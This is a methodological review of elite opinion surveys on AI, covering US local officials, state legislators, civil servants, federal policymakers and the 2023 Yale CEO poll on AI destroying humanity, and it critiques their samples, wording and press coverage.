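A pollster could learn more by combining a survey of MPs with the list of those who signed ControlAI's statement. About 47 of the 650 MPs had signed by May 2026, so a representative sample of 108 should include about eight signatories. If 20 replied, the pollster could partly correct for their overrepresentation by weighting the results, and could do the same for sponsors of AI bills. The survey could also include a separate question about each claim in the statement. Answers from the roughly 100 respondents who had not signed would give a first estimate of how many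 MPs agree without saying so publicly.

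## Elected local officials in the United States

Two academic teams have used CivicPulse to survey several hundred county commissioners, mayors and town councillors at a time about AI, whereas polls of MPs and congressional aides usually reach about a hundred people. The study by Hatz and colleagues is probably the best-documented survey of political elites on AI. The researchers published the questionnaire, preregistered their analysis plan and listed their departures from it, so readers can trace the work from the invitation list to the main results.

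### Who answered

CivicPulse drew a separate random sample for each of two waves. The first ran from 1 April to 29 May 2022 and produced 524 complete responses. The second ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023 and produced 504. (The first wave's dates are from the article's methods section; its introduction gives May and June.) OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, about six months from each.

Across both waves, 63% of respondents served municipalities, 23% townships and 14% counties. About two-thirds had a college degree. Among those who gave the information, 72% were men, 87% were white and 59% were born in 1960 or earlier. Their localities were larger, more Democratic and better educated than the typical locality, though the differences were small. The article's main text gives no response rate, so readers cannot calculate how much non-response might have affected the results.

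The "Republicans" and "Democrats" in the AI study by Hatz and colleagues probably include many officials who would describe themselves as independents. The researchers combined questions about party and ideology, which left 57% of the sample as Republicans, 36% as Democrats and only 7% as independents. In a CivicPulse survey from early 2025, 30% of local leaders called themselves independent, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. Nearly half of those leaders sat on school boards, which may explain part of the difference.

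### Fifteen items out of thirty-two

The survey used a planned missing design, in which each respondent sees only a random subset of the items. Everyone answered the general question on whether government should regulate AI, and the other items came in four sets.

| Set | Items | Shown to each official | Expected answers per item | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local effects, rated from decrease to increase | 6 | 3 | 514 | ±4.3 points |
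| Local effects, rated from worsen to improve | 5 | 3 | 617 | ±3.9 points |
| Effects beyond the local community | 6 | 4 | 685 | ±3.7 points |
| Federal policies | 15 | 5 | 343 | ±5.3 points |

The margins of error come from the usual formula for a random sample. The number of answers is less certain for the first three sets, because the article reports less missing data than the design allows. It reports that 39–46% of answers are missing for the first set, but under the design at least half should be missing on average. The 66–69% it reports for the policies fits the design.

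Each official sees a random selection of items, so the blanks for items they weren't shown don't bias the results the way refusals to take part can. But showing each official only k of m items multiplies an item's margin of error by √(m/k). Each official saw 5 of the 15 policies, so the margin grows by a factor of √(15/5), or 1.73, from 3.1 points for the full sample to 5.3.

Analyses that relate one item to another have a much smaller sample. The chance that an official saw both policies in a given pair is 5/15 × 4/14, or 9.5%. For example, only about 98 officials rated both safety rules and bias audits, so results about that pair have a margin of error of about 10 points. Someone commissioning a survey should decide in advance which pairs of answers matter and show both items in each pair to the same respondents.

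The researchers filled in missing answers by multiple imputation so that their statistical models could include every official. Software predicts a missing answer from the respondent's other answers and characteristics, then fills in the real answer of someone with a similar prediction. They created 120 completed datasets this way, and the variation between them shows how much uncertainty the filled-in answers add. The percentages in the article use only answers that officials gave.

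The models test whether answers to more than 30 questions vary with gender, age, education, race, party, year and the combination of party and year. Of these more than 200 tests, about ten would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The pre-analysis plan fixed the comparisons and the model before anyone analysed the answers, which left less room for picking out striking results.

Hatz and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth of m with 0.05 × k/m. In a batch of 200 tests, the 20th smallest p-value would have to be about 0.005 or lower, a tenth of the usual 0.05 threshold. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings, but it also misses some real differences.

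### What officials expected from AI

The questions asked about the years 2025 to 2050. These shares combine both waves.

| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Less data security | 64% |
| More innovation in the US | 62% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Higher probability of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
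| Better local transport and infrastructure | 51% |
| Worse mental health | 49% |
| More international conflicts | 49% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

On the national economy, 38% expected AI to bring growth and 24% expected decline.

The question about great-power war is the closest the survey comes to catastrophic risk, but it measures only whether officials think AI will make such a war more or less likely, not by how much. An official who thinks AI will raise the chance from 1% to 1.1% gives the same answer as one who thinks AI will raise it from 1% to 30%. The 56% figure therefore shows that many local politicians think AI makes a great-power war more likely, but not that they expect one. Another 24% said they did not know, one of the highest rates in the survey.

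Two other details are worth checking against the questionnaire before quoting them. According to the methods section, officials could not choose "I don't know" for the national effects, yet 22% to 26% are reported as giving that answer on three of them. The shares for the economy add up to 100% only if the "don't knows" are included, so officials evidently had the option. The text also lists inequality among the things more officials expected to decrease (38% against 10%), but the introduction describes officials as expecting harm, so the 38% probably expected inequality to get worse.

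Most of the officials (54%) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position. When asked whether their local government would face such decisions in the next few years, 57% thought it unlikely and 34% thought it likely. The answer options for this question were probabilities of 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Omitting 50% stopped respondents from using it to avoid a choice, but they could still say they had no idea.

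Gender and education predicted expectations better than party did. Men were more optimistic than women about AI's effects on mental health, quality of life and the economy. Officials with more education were more likely to expect increased surveillance and less likely to expect a higher risk of great-power war.

### Where the parties divide

Across both waves, 64% of officials agreed that government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. The article calls the other 19% "don't knows", but it also says this question had no such option, so these officials probably chose the middle of the five-point scale. Most of the specific policies the researchers highlighted also had majority support.

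The last column below shows how much higher Democrats scored than Republicans on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The figures are twice the published coefficients because the researchers coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2. They strictly apply only to 2022, because the model estimates changes in the party gap between waves separately, though none of those changes was statistically significant.

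| Federal policy | Officials' view | Party gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% support | Not significant |
| Retraining for people at risk of losing jobs to automation | 76% support | 0.56 |
| Rules to ensure that deployed AI is safe, robust and fair | 72% support | 0.61 |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% support | 0.72 |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% support | 0.79 |
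| Bias audits for AI used in employment decisions | 52% support | 0.77 |
| Wage subsidies where wages decline | More oppose than support | 1.28 |
| Ban on police use of facial recognition | More oppose than support | Not significant |
| Universal basic income | 58% oppose | 1.72 |

The parties differed significantly on 13 of the 15 policies but on only two of the 17 expected effects. This contrast is more convincing because each policy item had fewer answers, which made a gap of a given size harder to detect. Republicans were less hopeful than Democrats about the two effects, physical health and quality of life. Their weaker support for regulation therefore doesn't seem to come from greater optimism about AI.

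The gaps between the parties were widest where AI policy overlaps with older arguments about taxes and welfare. Besides basic income and wage subsidies, they reached 1.32 points for higher corporate taxes and 1.11 for a stronger safety net. The gaps were about half that size for rules about AI systems themselves. Averaging answers about basic income with answers about AI policies will therefore make the parties look further apart on AI than they are.

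The 72% support for safety rules does not show support for any particular law. Few politicians would object to regulation that "ensures" AI is safe and fair, and the survey question included no cost, agency or penalty. It also covered only deployed systems, so it did not measure whether officials want government to restrict the development of dangerous models before release.

### Did ChatGPT change their minds?

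The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 (55% in the article's conclusion) to 74% in 2023. Republican support rose from 43% to 68%, and Democratic support from 75% to 84%. The 64% figure for both years combined is an average of two quite different results.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise of 18 points, since with samples of this size a difference of more than about 6 points would be statistically significant. Party mix does not explain it either, because the second sample was slightly more Republican (59%, up from 55%). With the 2022 party mix, its support for regulation would have been about 75%.

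It is less certain that Republicans moved further than Democrats. In simple percentages, the Republican rise was 16 points larger, and chance would usually produce a difference of no more than 11, although Democrats had less room to rise. The difference was not significant in the researchers' model, which uses the full five-point scale, applies weights and corrects for multiple tests.

The survey cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the change, although the timing suggests it played a part. Different officials answered each wave, so the results don't show whether any individual changed position. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had not heard of ChatGPT. Between the waves, companies also released GPT-4, Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and several image generators. State legislators introduced more than five times as many AI bills in 2023 as in 2022. Hatz and colleagues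 acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. President Biden's executive order on AI was not one of them, because he issued it in October 2023, after the second wave had closed.

Another possible explanation is that the second wave, in 2023, attracted more officials who like regulation in general. If so, support should also have risen for stronger antitrust policy, data privacy rules and bias audits, but the researchers found no significant change in support for any of the 15 policies. This test is weak because only about 170 officials rated each policy in each wave, so a change of less than about 11 points could easily have gone undetected, even before the correction for multiple tests.

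Officials' expectations about AI's effects didn't change significantly either. If ChatGPT had persuaded officials to support regulation by frightening them, more of them should have expected misinformation, job losses or war in 2023 than in 2022. Perhaps they already believed in 2022 that AI would bring these harms, but did not yet see AI as a matter for government. Or they may have heard in the news that AI needs regulation and adopted that view without thinking further about its effects. The second possibility would also explain why support for the specific item on safety rules did not clearly rise along with support for regulation in general.

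The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction halfway through the second wave, so comparing responses from before and after it could show whether support for regulation then rose. If replies came in evenly, about 250 officials answered before the statement and 250 after, enough to detect an increase of about 9 points. Early and late respondents may differ in other ways, but the comparison would separate the statement's effect from the effects of events in the previous year.

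### Which uses of AI officials accepted in 2020

Officials who want AI regulated may still support its use in emergency call centres. In October 2020, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about nine uses of AI. The table shows net support for each use, which is the share in favour minus the share against.

| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
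| Surveillance of criminal suspects, including by facial recognition | +20 |
| Responding to 911 calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promotion of local officials | −25 |
| General monitoring of civilians for illegal behaviour | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |
| Decisions about the transplant list | Negative; no figure in the text |

Officials disliked uses where AI might decide someone's punishment, job or medical treatment. They were more comfortable with AI that supplies information to people, unless it was used to monitor the whole population. Their responses on military surveillance and military force differed by 50 points, so a single question about "military AI" would have been hard to interpret.

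Horowitz and Kahn asked in more detail about self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Average support was close to the middle of the five-point scale for both (3.14 for the cars and 2.96 for surgery). Officials supported the cars more but also worried more about their safety, perhaps because a crash can hurt bystanders while a failed operation harms only the patient. About half were as willing to ride in a self-driving car as they were to support such cars as policy, 10% were more willing to ride, and 39% were less willing. This last group may have been keeping an open mind as regulators, or they may have exaggerated their support.

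Concern about biased algorithms was the most consistent predictor, linked to lower support for all nine uses. Putting privacy ahead of information gathering was linked to lower support for eight. Horowitz and Kahn most emphasize officials' own experience with AI, but in their table it was significant for only five uses, and these did not include facial recognition, which they mention in their abstract. The table counts results as significant at the 10% level, so with 12 predictors and nine uses, about 11 of the 108 results would pass by chance. Isolated findings, such as the link between local unemployment and views on the transplant list, therefore deserve little trust.

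Party had no consistent effect on support for AI, and the differences seem to have depended partly on the application. Republicans were more favourable to facial recognition of suspects and to AI in the use of force, while Democrats were more favourable to AI for transplant decisions and 911 calls.

Experience with AI was a clearer predictor of support for self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. The researchers scored experience from 0 to 3, based on whether officials used AI at home or at work and whether they used services such as Netflix or Pandora, which recommend films or music. Each step up the scale was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving cars and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery. Frequent users of ride-hailing apps were also more supportive of self-driving cars. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that these officials were already used to letting someone else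 drive.

These links don't prove that using AI makes officials favour it, because people who like new technology are more likely both to use AI and to approve of it. The measure is also out of date. In 2020, 40% of respondents reported no experience of AI, and a Netflix subscription counted towards a higher score. A pollster repeating the study would have to ask which AI tools officials use and for what.

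### What has been asked since 2023

No known survey has repeated the question on government regulation with local officials since June 2023. The 74% figure therefore dates from a time when respondents had known chatbots for only a few months. It could have risen since then as AI spread, or fallen as the parties took clearer positions.

CivicPulse has continued to survey local officials on other subjects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Polarization in America* describes a survey of 1,399 of them, including school board leaders, in September and October 2025. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2026) reports that large majorities saw value in online calendars (80%) and recordings of board meetings (75%), but that officials agreed less about complex tools such as AI. AI came up only as a tool for involving residents, so the results don't show whether officials consider it dangerous.

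Smaller, more local studies suggest that local governments began using AI sooner than many officials expected. Croce and Siddiki conclude from their New York survey that many local governments already use consumer AI tools. In Michigan, researchers at the state university published a report on police surveillance technology in April 2025. The Michigan Daily's *Michigan Public Policy Survey suggests uncertainty among local officials* (2025) describes local leaders as unsure about introducing AI in that field.

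A future survey on AI risk could borrow the design of the Michigan Public Policy Survey. It invites the top elected and appointed officials of all 1,856 local governments in the state, according to its *Michigan local leaders’ perspectives on preparing for the end of ARPA funding* (2025). CLOSUP's *Spring 2025 Michigan Public Policy Survey Homepage* reports that 72% of those governments responded in spring 2025. If half of the governments that responded wanted federal AI rules, the share among all of them would be between 36% and 64%, whatever the governments that didn't respond wanted. With a 10% response rate, the range would be 5% to 95%.

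The Michigan method also has drawbacks. It covers only one state and gives each government equal weight, so a village of a few hundred residents counts as much as Detroit. Some respondents are appointed managers, who may see AI differently from the politicians they work for. But the researchers already have contacts and respondents who are used to taking part, which most elite surveys lack, and repeating the regulation question from 2022 and 2023 would add only one line to the questionnaire.

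## State legislators, public managers and civil servants

Only two known surveys have asked American state legislators how government should regulate AI. Researchers survey public managers and civil servants more often, but mainly about whether they use AI and feel ready for it.

### State legislators on regulation

The only survey to cover most of the country dates from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that the researchers emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The abstract calls the respondents legislators, but the methods section counts "legislative offices", so aides may have filled in some of the forms. In late 2021, two of the researchers had studied how stories about AI influence state legislators,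 according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The survey was a follow-up to that work, so some offices may already have heard from the team about AI.

Of respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties agreed more about the dangers of AI than about how to address them.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
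|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
| Prefer industry self-regulation | 0% | 8% |

The sample contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between them must reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 29-point gap on formal regulation meets that threshold, but the six-point gap on ethical risks does not. The smaller gap is only weak evidence that the parties agree, because the true gap could plausibly be as wide as 22 points.

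Republicans made up 65% of the sample and 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for this would raise overall support for formal regulation only from about 48% to 51%. Non-response is a much bigger problem, because a reader who assumes nothing about the 7,226 offices that didn't reply can conclude only that between 1% and 99% of state legislators wanted to start regulating.

Some of the wording also made agreement easy. Hardly anybody would oppose the "careful management" of AI, and 96% supported it. In the question on ethical risks, legislators had to choose between the view that AI's benefits are tremendous and its risks not too difficult to address, and the view that the risks are a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. Neither view fit a legislator who expected both tremendous benefits and serious risks.

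Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state laws through committee hearings and votes, a rare check on what such answers mean in practice. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that help decide who is released before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, but opponents disputed that the bias existed. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect them, and the bill passed unanimously. Also in 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. When a 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against it. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

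The 73% of respondents who called "social and ethical risks" a major concern would therefore probably have split along party lines once a bill named racial bias as the risk. But in 2022 Colorado restricted facial recognition with some Republican support, after six academics had testified in favour and only two witnesses against. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they cannot say how often such disagreements stopped a bill from passing.

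The other survey, the Gongwer-Werth poll, is recent but covers only the Ohio General Assembly. It is an anonymous, recurring survey run by a news service and the firm Paul Werth Associates. The firm's chief executive, Ratchford, explains in *Not Everything is Polarized at the Ohio Statehouse* (2022) that the poll shows businesses, associations and lobbyists what legislators think before they make policy. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 members, or 30% of the 132 seats, answered six questions on AI in March 2026. A later edition on the midterm elections drew replies from 35%, according to The Marietta Times' *Survey of Ohio lawmakers reveals predictions for 2026 midterms* (2026), so about a third may be the usual response rate.

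| Who should regulate AI? | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
| States | 7% | 40% |
| Nobody | 0% | 8% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |

These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 73% 11 people and the 40% 10 people. Even in a sample this small, the 45-point gap on federal regulation is unlikely to be due to chance.

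The Ohio Republicans preferred state rules even though a Republican president was promoting preemption at the time. But the poll did not measure support for preemption, since a legislator can want federal rules without wanting Congress to strike down Ohio's. The federal and state answers for each party also add up to 100%, so the results include no support for a mixture of the two, which was the most popular choice among congressional aides when Capitol Pulse offered it. No known survey has asked state legislators directly about preemption or catastrophic risk.

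Axios concludes that the lawmakers see AI as a positive advance, partly because only 10% chose job displacement as their primary view of it and 3% said people should avoid it. Those percentages represent just four members and one member, respectively. The question also asked only for a primary view, so it did not capture secondary worries. A legislator who mostly thinks of AI as a way to save time may still expect it to eliminate jobs.

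### Why managers are asked about readiness

Surveys of public managers tend to ask what stops governments from using AI, largely because the organisations that pay for the surveys train officials, advise agencies or sell them software. The respondents' jobs also shape the questions. A city manager can decide whether the water department buys leak-detection software, but has no vote on licensing AI developers. Career civil servants must also stay politically neutral, which makes it awkward to ask them whether a bill is a good idea.

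Some of these surveys treat risks as another obstacle to adoption, as the federal survey by EY (2026) does in a chapter called "Risk and barriers". A manager may call her city unready for AI because she fears that a chatbot will leak residents' data or because she has no money for training, and a manager who calls his city fully ready may still believe that AI threatens humanity. Readiness is therefore better evidence of whether officials could carry out an AI law than of how they view AI's risks. For example, a state that requires bias audits of public systems needs managers who know which of their systems use AI.

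The **Public Technology Institute** (PTI), which trains local-government technology officials, surveyed some of them in July and August 2024. Route Fifty's *Less than half of local IT leaders not ready for AI* reports that PTI contacted 200 people, including its own members and the students and graduates of a course it runs with Rutgers University. Fifty-five replied. Smart Cities Dive (2024) puts the number surveyed at more than 200, apparently counting invitations.

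Of the 55 respondents, 38% (21) said their government was not prepared at all to use AI safely, 46% (25) said it was somewhat prepared and 9% (five) said it was fully prepared. The other 7% had no plans to use AI. Route Fifty calls the sample representative, but it is a convenience sample of people with ties to PTI. Their governments may be better prepared than most, or their training may have made them more aware of what their governments lack.

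The reports also differ on what PTI asked. Route Fifty says 53% were developing policies to govern their agencies' use of AI. StateScoop's *Many local governments ‘unprepared’ for safe AI use* gives the same 53% as the answer to a question about limiting AI's effects on the workforce. An official who was writing a policy on data privacy might have answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

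The share of respondents expecting AI to bring "dramatic change" within three years fell from 58% in 2023 to 53% in 2024. Route Fifty suggests that this shows hype was fading, but in a sample of 55 the difference is about three people. No later edition of the survey is known, and the 2024 answers are too old to show how ready local governments are in 2026.

The same article reports that only a minority of "government leaders" were worried about AI displacing workers, but PTI had surveyed people who run, or are learning to run, local IT departments, so the finding doesn't represent government leaders in general. IT managers know the systems well, but they may be less worried about job losses than the head of a benefits office whose clerks a chatbot could replace.

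**City and county managers.** ICMA, the association of local-government managers, ran the larger survey of barriers to AI. That survey was earlier credited to the University of Maryland, which hosts the results. ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* reports 635 responses from April and May 2024, the vast majority from chief administrative officers and their assistants. These people run whole governments, so the results are a better guide to senior managers' views than PTI's. ICMA does not say how many people it invited.

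AI was a low priority for 48% of the respondents' governments and not a priority for another 19%. Just over half used it for none of the listed purposes, and 69% had taken no listed action on it, such as adopting a policy or training staff. The most common barrier was a lack of awareness and understanding (77%).

The survey's closest question to risk asked for up to three of the "most urgent implications" of AI use by the respondent's government.

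| Implication | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| AI-generated disinformation used to influence public policy | 70% |
| Public perception and trust | 56% |
| More cyberattacks | 47% |
| Privacy and security of residents' data | 46% |
| Digital divide, accessibility and equity | 20% |
| Workforce displacement and reskilling | 12% |
| Collaboration with other organisations | 12% |

Respondents could choose up to three items and chose 2.6 on average. Only 12% of managers put workforce displacement in their top three, but the other 88% may also have been concerned about it. The list did not include wrong decisions by AI systems or harm beyond the local government's own work.

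Managers' attention has since shifted to AI, which ICMA reports was the top issue in its latest member survey. ICMA also says members are concerned that other levels of government want to stop them regulating the local effects of data centres. In a survey of state and local IT leaders, EY (2025) found that 82% were concerned about AI making cyberattacks more sophisticated and 78% about the lack of clear rules or standards for developing AI. The 78% could include both officials who want strict limits on AI and officials who only want to know what they are allowed to buy.

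Sponsors of federal surveys also report percentages of respondents as percentages of agencies. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *New Google Public Sector research shows that nearly 90% of federal agencies* that these agencies were "already using AI". The figure comes from 250 IT leaders and influencers, several of whom may work for the same agency, and according to ExecutiveGov it includes respondents who only intend to adopt AI. Similarly, EY (2026) reports that 38% of federal agencies have a unified strategy for governing AI, based on a survey of 131 managers in finance, IT and human resources.

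### The Penta survey of federal policymakers

Penta Group's survey had 2,060 respondents, far more than any other poll on AI of people in federal policymaking. Its best-known result is that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios reports that about 60% use AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). Daily use was higher among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI at work altogether, compared with 5% of Republicans.

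Penta helps companies anticipate what policymakers will do, and it has published little about its method. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) gives the survey dates as 3 February to 20 April 2026. It also lists who the 2,060 respondents were: people in Congress, the administration and the agencies, as well as "key opinion formers", a group Axios leaves out. Penta does not define this term, which could cover lobbyists, journalists or think-tank staff. But the same post later calls the data "a survey of sitting members".

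Members of Congress and their senior aides are probably a small part of Penta's sample. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues invited only about 1,050 senior congressional aides, and most did not reply, so Penta would have needed extraordinary access to find most of its respondents in Congress.

Readers cannot check how Penta recruited respondents, how many declined, whether it weighted the answers or how it assigned a party to career officials. If the 2025 sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 2.5 points, so the ten-point rise needs another explanation. A real increase is plausible because AI use has grown quickly, but part of the rise could have come from adding younger staff or more people from outside government to the sample.

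Penta also asked which areas most need additional federal regulation. AI came first, with 51% putting it in their top three, followed by cryptocurrencies and digital assets at 34%. If respondents had picked at random from the 18 areas, each would have received about 17%. The question measures priority rather than support for more regulation. Respondents used about 95% of their available choices, so even those who dislike regulation must mostly have named three areas. They could also have chosen AI out of concern about deepfakes, job losses or loss of control.

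### Civil servants

Surveys of government employees show that their use of AI has grown quickly. According to Smart Cities Dive, Gallup found that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, and that 21% used it daily or several times a week. Only 37% said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* (2026) puts use in the private sector at a similar 41%. In a January 2025 MissionSquare Research Institute survey of 2,000 state and local employees, 46% used AI at work and 17% used it every day.

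British surveys have also asked what officials expect from AI. PublicTechnology's *Two thirds of officials expect AI to benefit government* (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 101 civil servants at or above higher executive officer, a junior management grade. Of these, 65% expected adopting AI "along the lines outlined by the government" to have a positive effect on the civil service, 71% expected better productivity and 57% expected savings. YouGov had asked MPs the same questions that March, which allows readers to compare their answers with those of officials.

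Weighting makes the poll less precise than its sample size suggests. The tables for YouGov's *Civil servants on Whitehall* show that 16 of the 101 respondents count as 40 after weighting, which widens the margin of error on the 65% figure from about 9 points to 11. The question also asked officials to judge their employer's plan, and only for its effect on the civil service, so an official could expect faster paperwork and still fear what AI will do outside Whitehall.

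*Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) surveyed members of the FDA, the union for senior civil servants, which supported the project but left editorial control to the writers. Two-thirds of officials wanted more say in how their organisation introduces AI, according to *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (Markson, 2026). Union members may be keener than their colleagues to have a say, and officials could want one because they are enthusiastic about AI or because they are alarmed by it.

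The official Civil Service People Survey reaches far more people, because it runs across the whole British civil service. The 2025 edition was open from 23 September to 21 October and included two questions on AI for the first time. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that, on one of them, 27% said AI saves them at least an hour a week. The other asked how far staff expect technology to change their jobs (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). Neither question measures whether officials trust AI's output or think it could cause serious harm.

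The US government cancelled its staff survey for 2025, which normally draws about 500,000 responses. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that the Partnership for Public Service ran a replacement, which drew 11,000 responses. No known survey has asked civil servants in either country about catastrophic risk or loss of control.

A 2024 study by Giraldi, Rossi and Rudawska found that Italian civil servants viewed AI positively and expected it to support their work rather than replace them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), the review that summarises the study, does not give the sample size or question wording, so the finding cannot be compared with the British figure of 65%.

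## Chief executives and other business leaders

In June 2023, a Yale institute asked chief executives about catastrophe, a topic the surveys of civil servants did not cover. The institute reported that 42% of them thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, which is probably the most widely repeated figure from any elite survey on AI. Most business surveys since then have measured whether AI makes money for the firm, so they don't test this figure.

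### The Yale poll of June 2023

Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, led by the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, polled guests during an online summit and gave the results to CNN. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 119 chief executives answered, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of respondents.

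| Answer | Share | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity in five years | 8% | About 10 |
| AI could destroy humanity in ten years | 34% | About 40 |
| That could never happen, and they are "not worried" | 58% | About 69 |

No public copy of Yale's question sheet is known, so the exact wording is uncertain. Egan's wording is that AI "has the potential to destroy humanity", while *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, a report in the trade magazine Chief Executive, says that the 42% "expected it might". Egan's version is probably closer to the original. *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023) quotes another question from the same event, which asked what AI had "the greatest potential to transform" in the respondent's business.

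If the question did ask about "potential", it measured whether executives thought the outcome was possible, not how likely they thought it was. An executive who put the chance at one in ten thousand could truthfully agree, and so could one who put it at one in two. Since 58% said it could never happen, the median respondent would presumably have put the chance over the next ten years close to zero.

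The reported answer options also jump from ten years to never, so an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 2050 had no accurate answer to choose. Some executives with this view may have picked "ten years" as the nearest date and others "never", so the 42% could be too high or too low. The "never" option also combined a forecast with a statement about worry, so it didn't fit someone who was worried about a more distant danger. The three shares add up to 100%, so the published results include no "don't know" answers.

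The respondents were guests at an event that *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) describes as invitation-only. They were not a random sample of chief executives, so a margin of error would be meaningless. Sonnenfeld's guests tend to run large, famous companies, and their views may differ from those of people who run smaller, regional firms. They answered about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. Altman also took part in the summit, according to *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post by a guest at earlier summits.

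The figure also leaves out about 80 chief executives at the summit, since Sonnenfeld and Tian say that 200 joined and 119 answered. If none of those 80 thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, the share among all 200 would be 25%, and if all of them did, it would be about 66%. The magazine Chief Executive counts more than 250 participants, including people from government, media and academia, so the claim that all 119 respondents were chief executives depends on Yale having separated their votes from everyone else's.

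About 50 business leaders in the poll chose an answer saying that AI could destroy humanity within a decade. Sonnenfeld told CNN the results were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, he and Tian criticised both the "cheerleaders" for AI and the "alarmist fatalism" of its critics, and described at length how the guests' companies were using AI to handle customer service, detect fraud and manage supply chains.

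Many journalists overstated the result. Gizmodo's headline, *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*, presented a possibility as a prediction. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) attributed the belief to a "vast majority" of chief executives. Al-Sibai's *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade* gave an earlier deadline than most of the 42% had chosen, which was ten years from the poll, or 2033.

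### Is the danger overstated?

Yale also asked whether the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated. Egan reports that 42% said it was and 58% said it was not. Since 58% also said in the extinction question that AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% of respondents, or about 19 people, must have given both answers.

Those answers are compatible if the respondents were thinking of a smaller catastrophe, such as a collapse in employment. But Chief Executive reports the reverse of Egan's figures, with 42% thinking AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% thinking it could not. One of them may have misread a table in which "yes" meant "yes, it is overstated". Until Yale's question sheet is found, it is safer to leave out the "overstated" result and quote the three-way split on extinction, where the two reports are compatible.

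Al-Sibai calls it ironic that 42% also thought the risk was overblown, as if the same people had given both answers. The published totals don't show how many did, but most of those who thought the risk was overblown probably came from the 58% who were not worried.

Respondents agreed far more about the benefits, with 87% saying the opportunity was not overstated and 13% saying it was. At least 29% of respondents, or about 35 people, therefore believed both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that its promise was not exaggerated. The two beliefs are compatible, because a technology powerful enough to be very valuable may also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

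### Later polls by the same institute

Press reports and the organisers' articles on Yale's polls of June 2024, June 2025 and September 2025 don't mention a repeat of the extinction question. Anyone quoting the 42% should therefore give its date, because it describes what some executives thought about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and no later result shows whether the share has since risen or fallen.

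In June 2024, the institute asked about 200 chief executives about regulating the internet. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reports that 85% favoured stronger regulation of social media platforms and that 100% of those voting favoured a bill on children's safety online. Unanimity is unusual in a group that size, so perhaps few people voted or the mood of the event influenced the answers. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) again concentrated on what companies were doing with AI.

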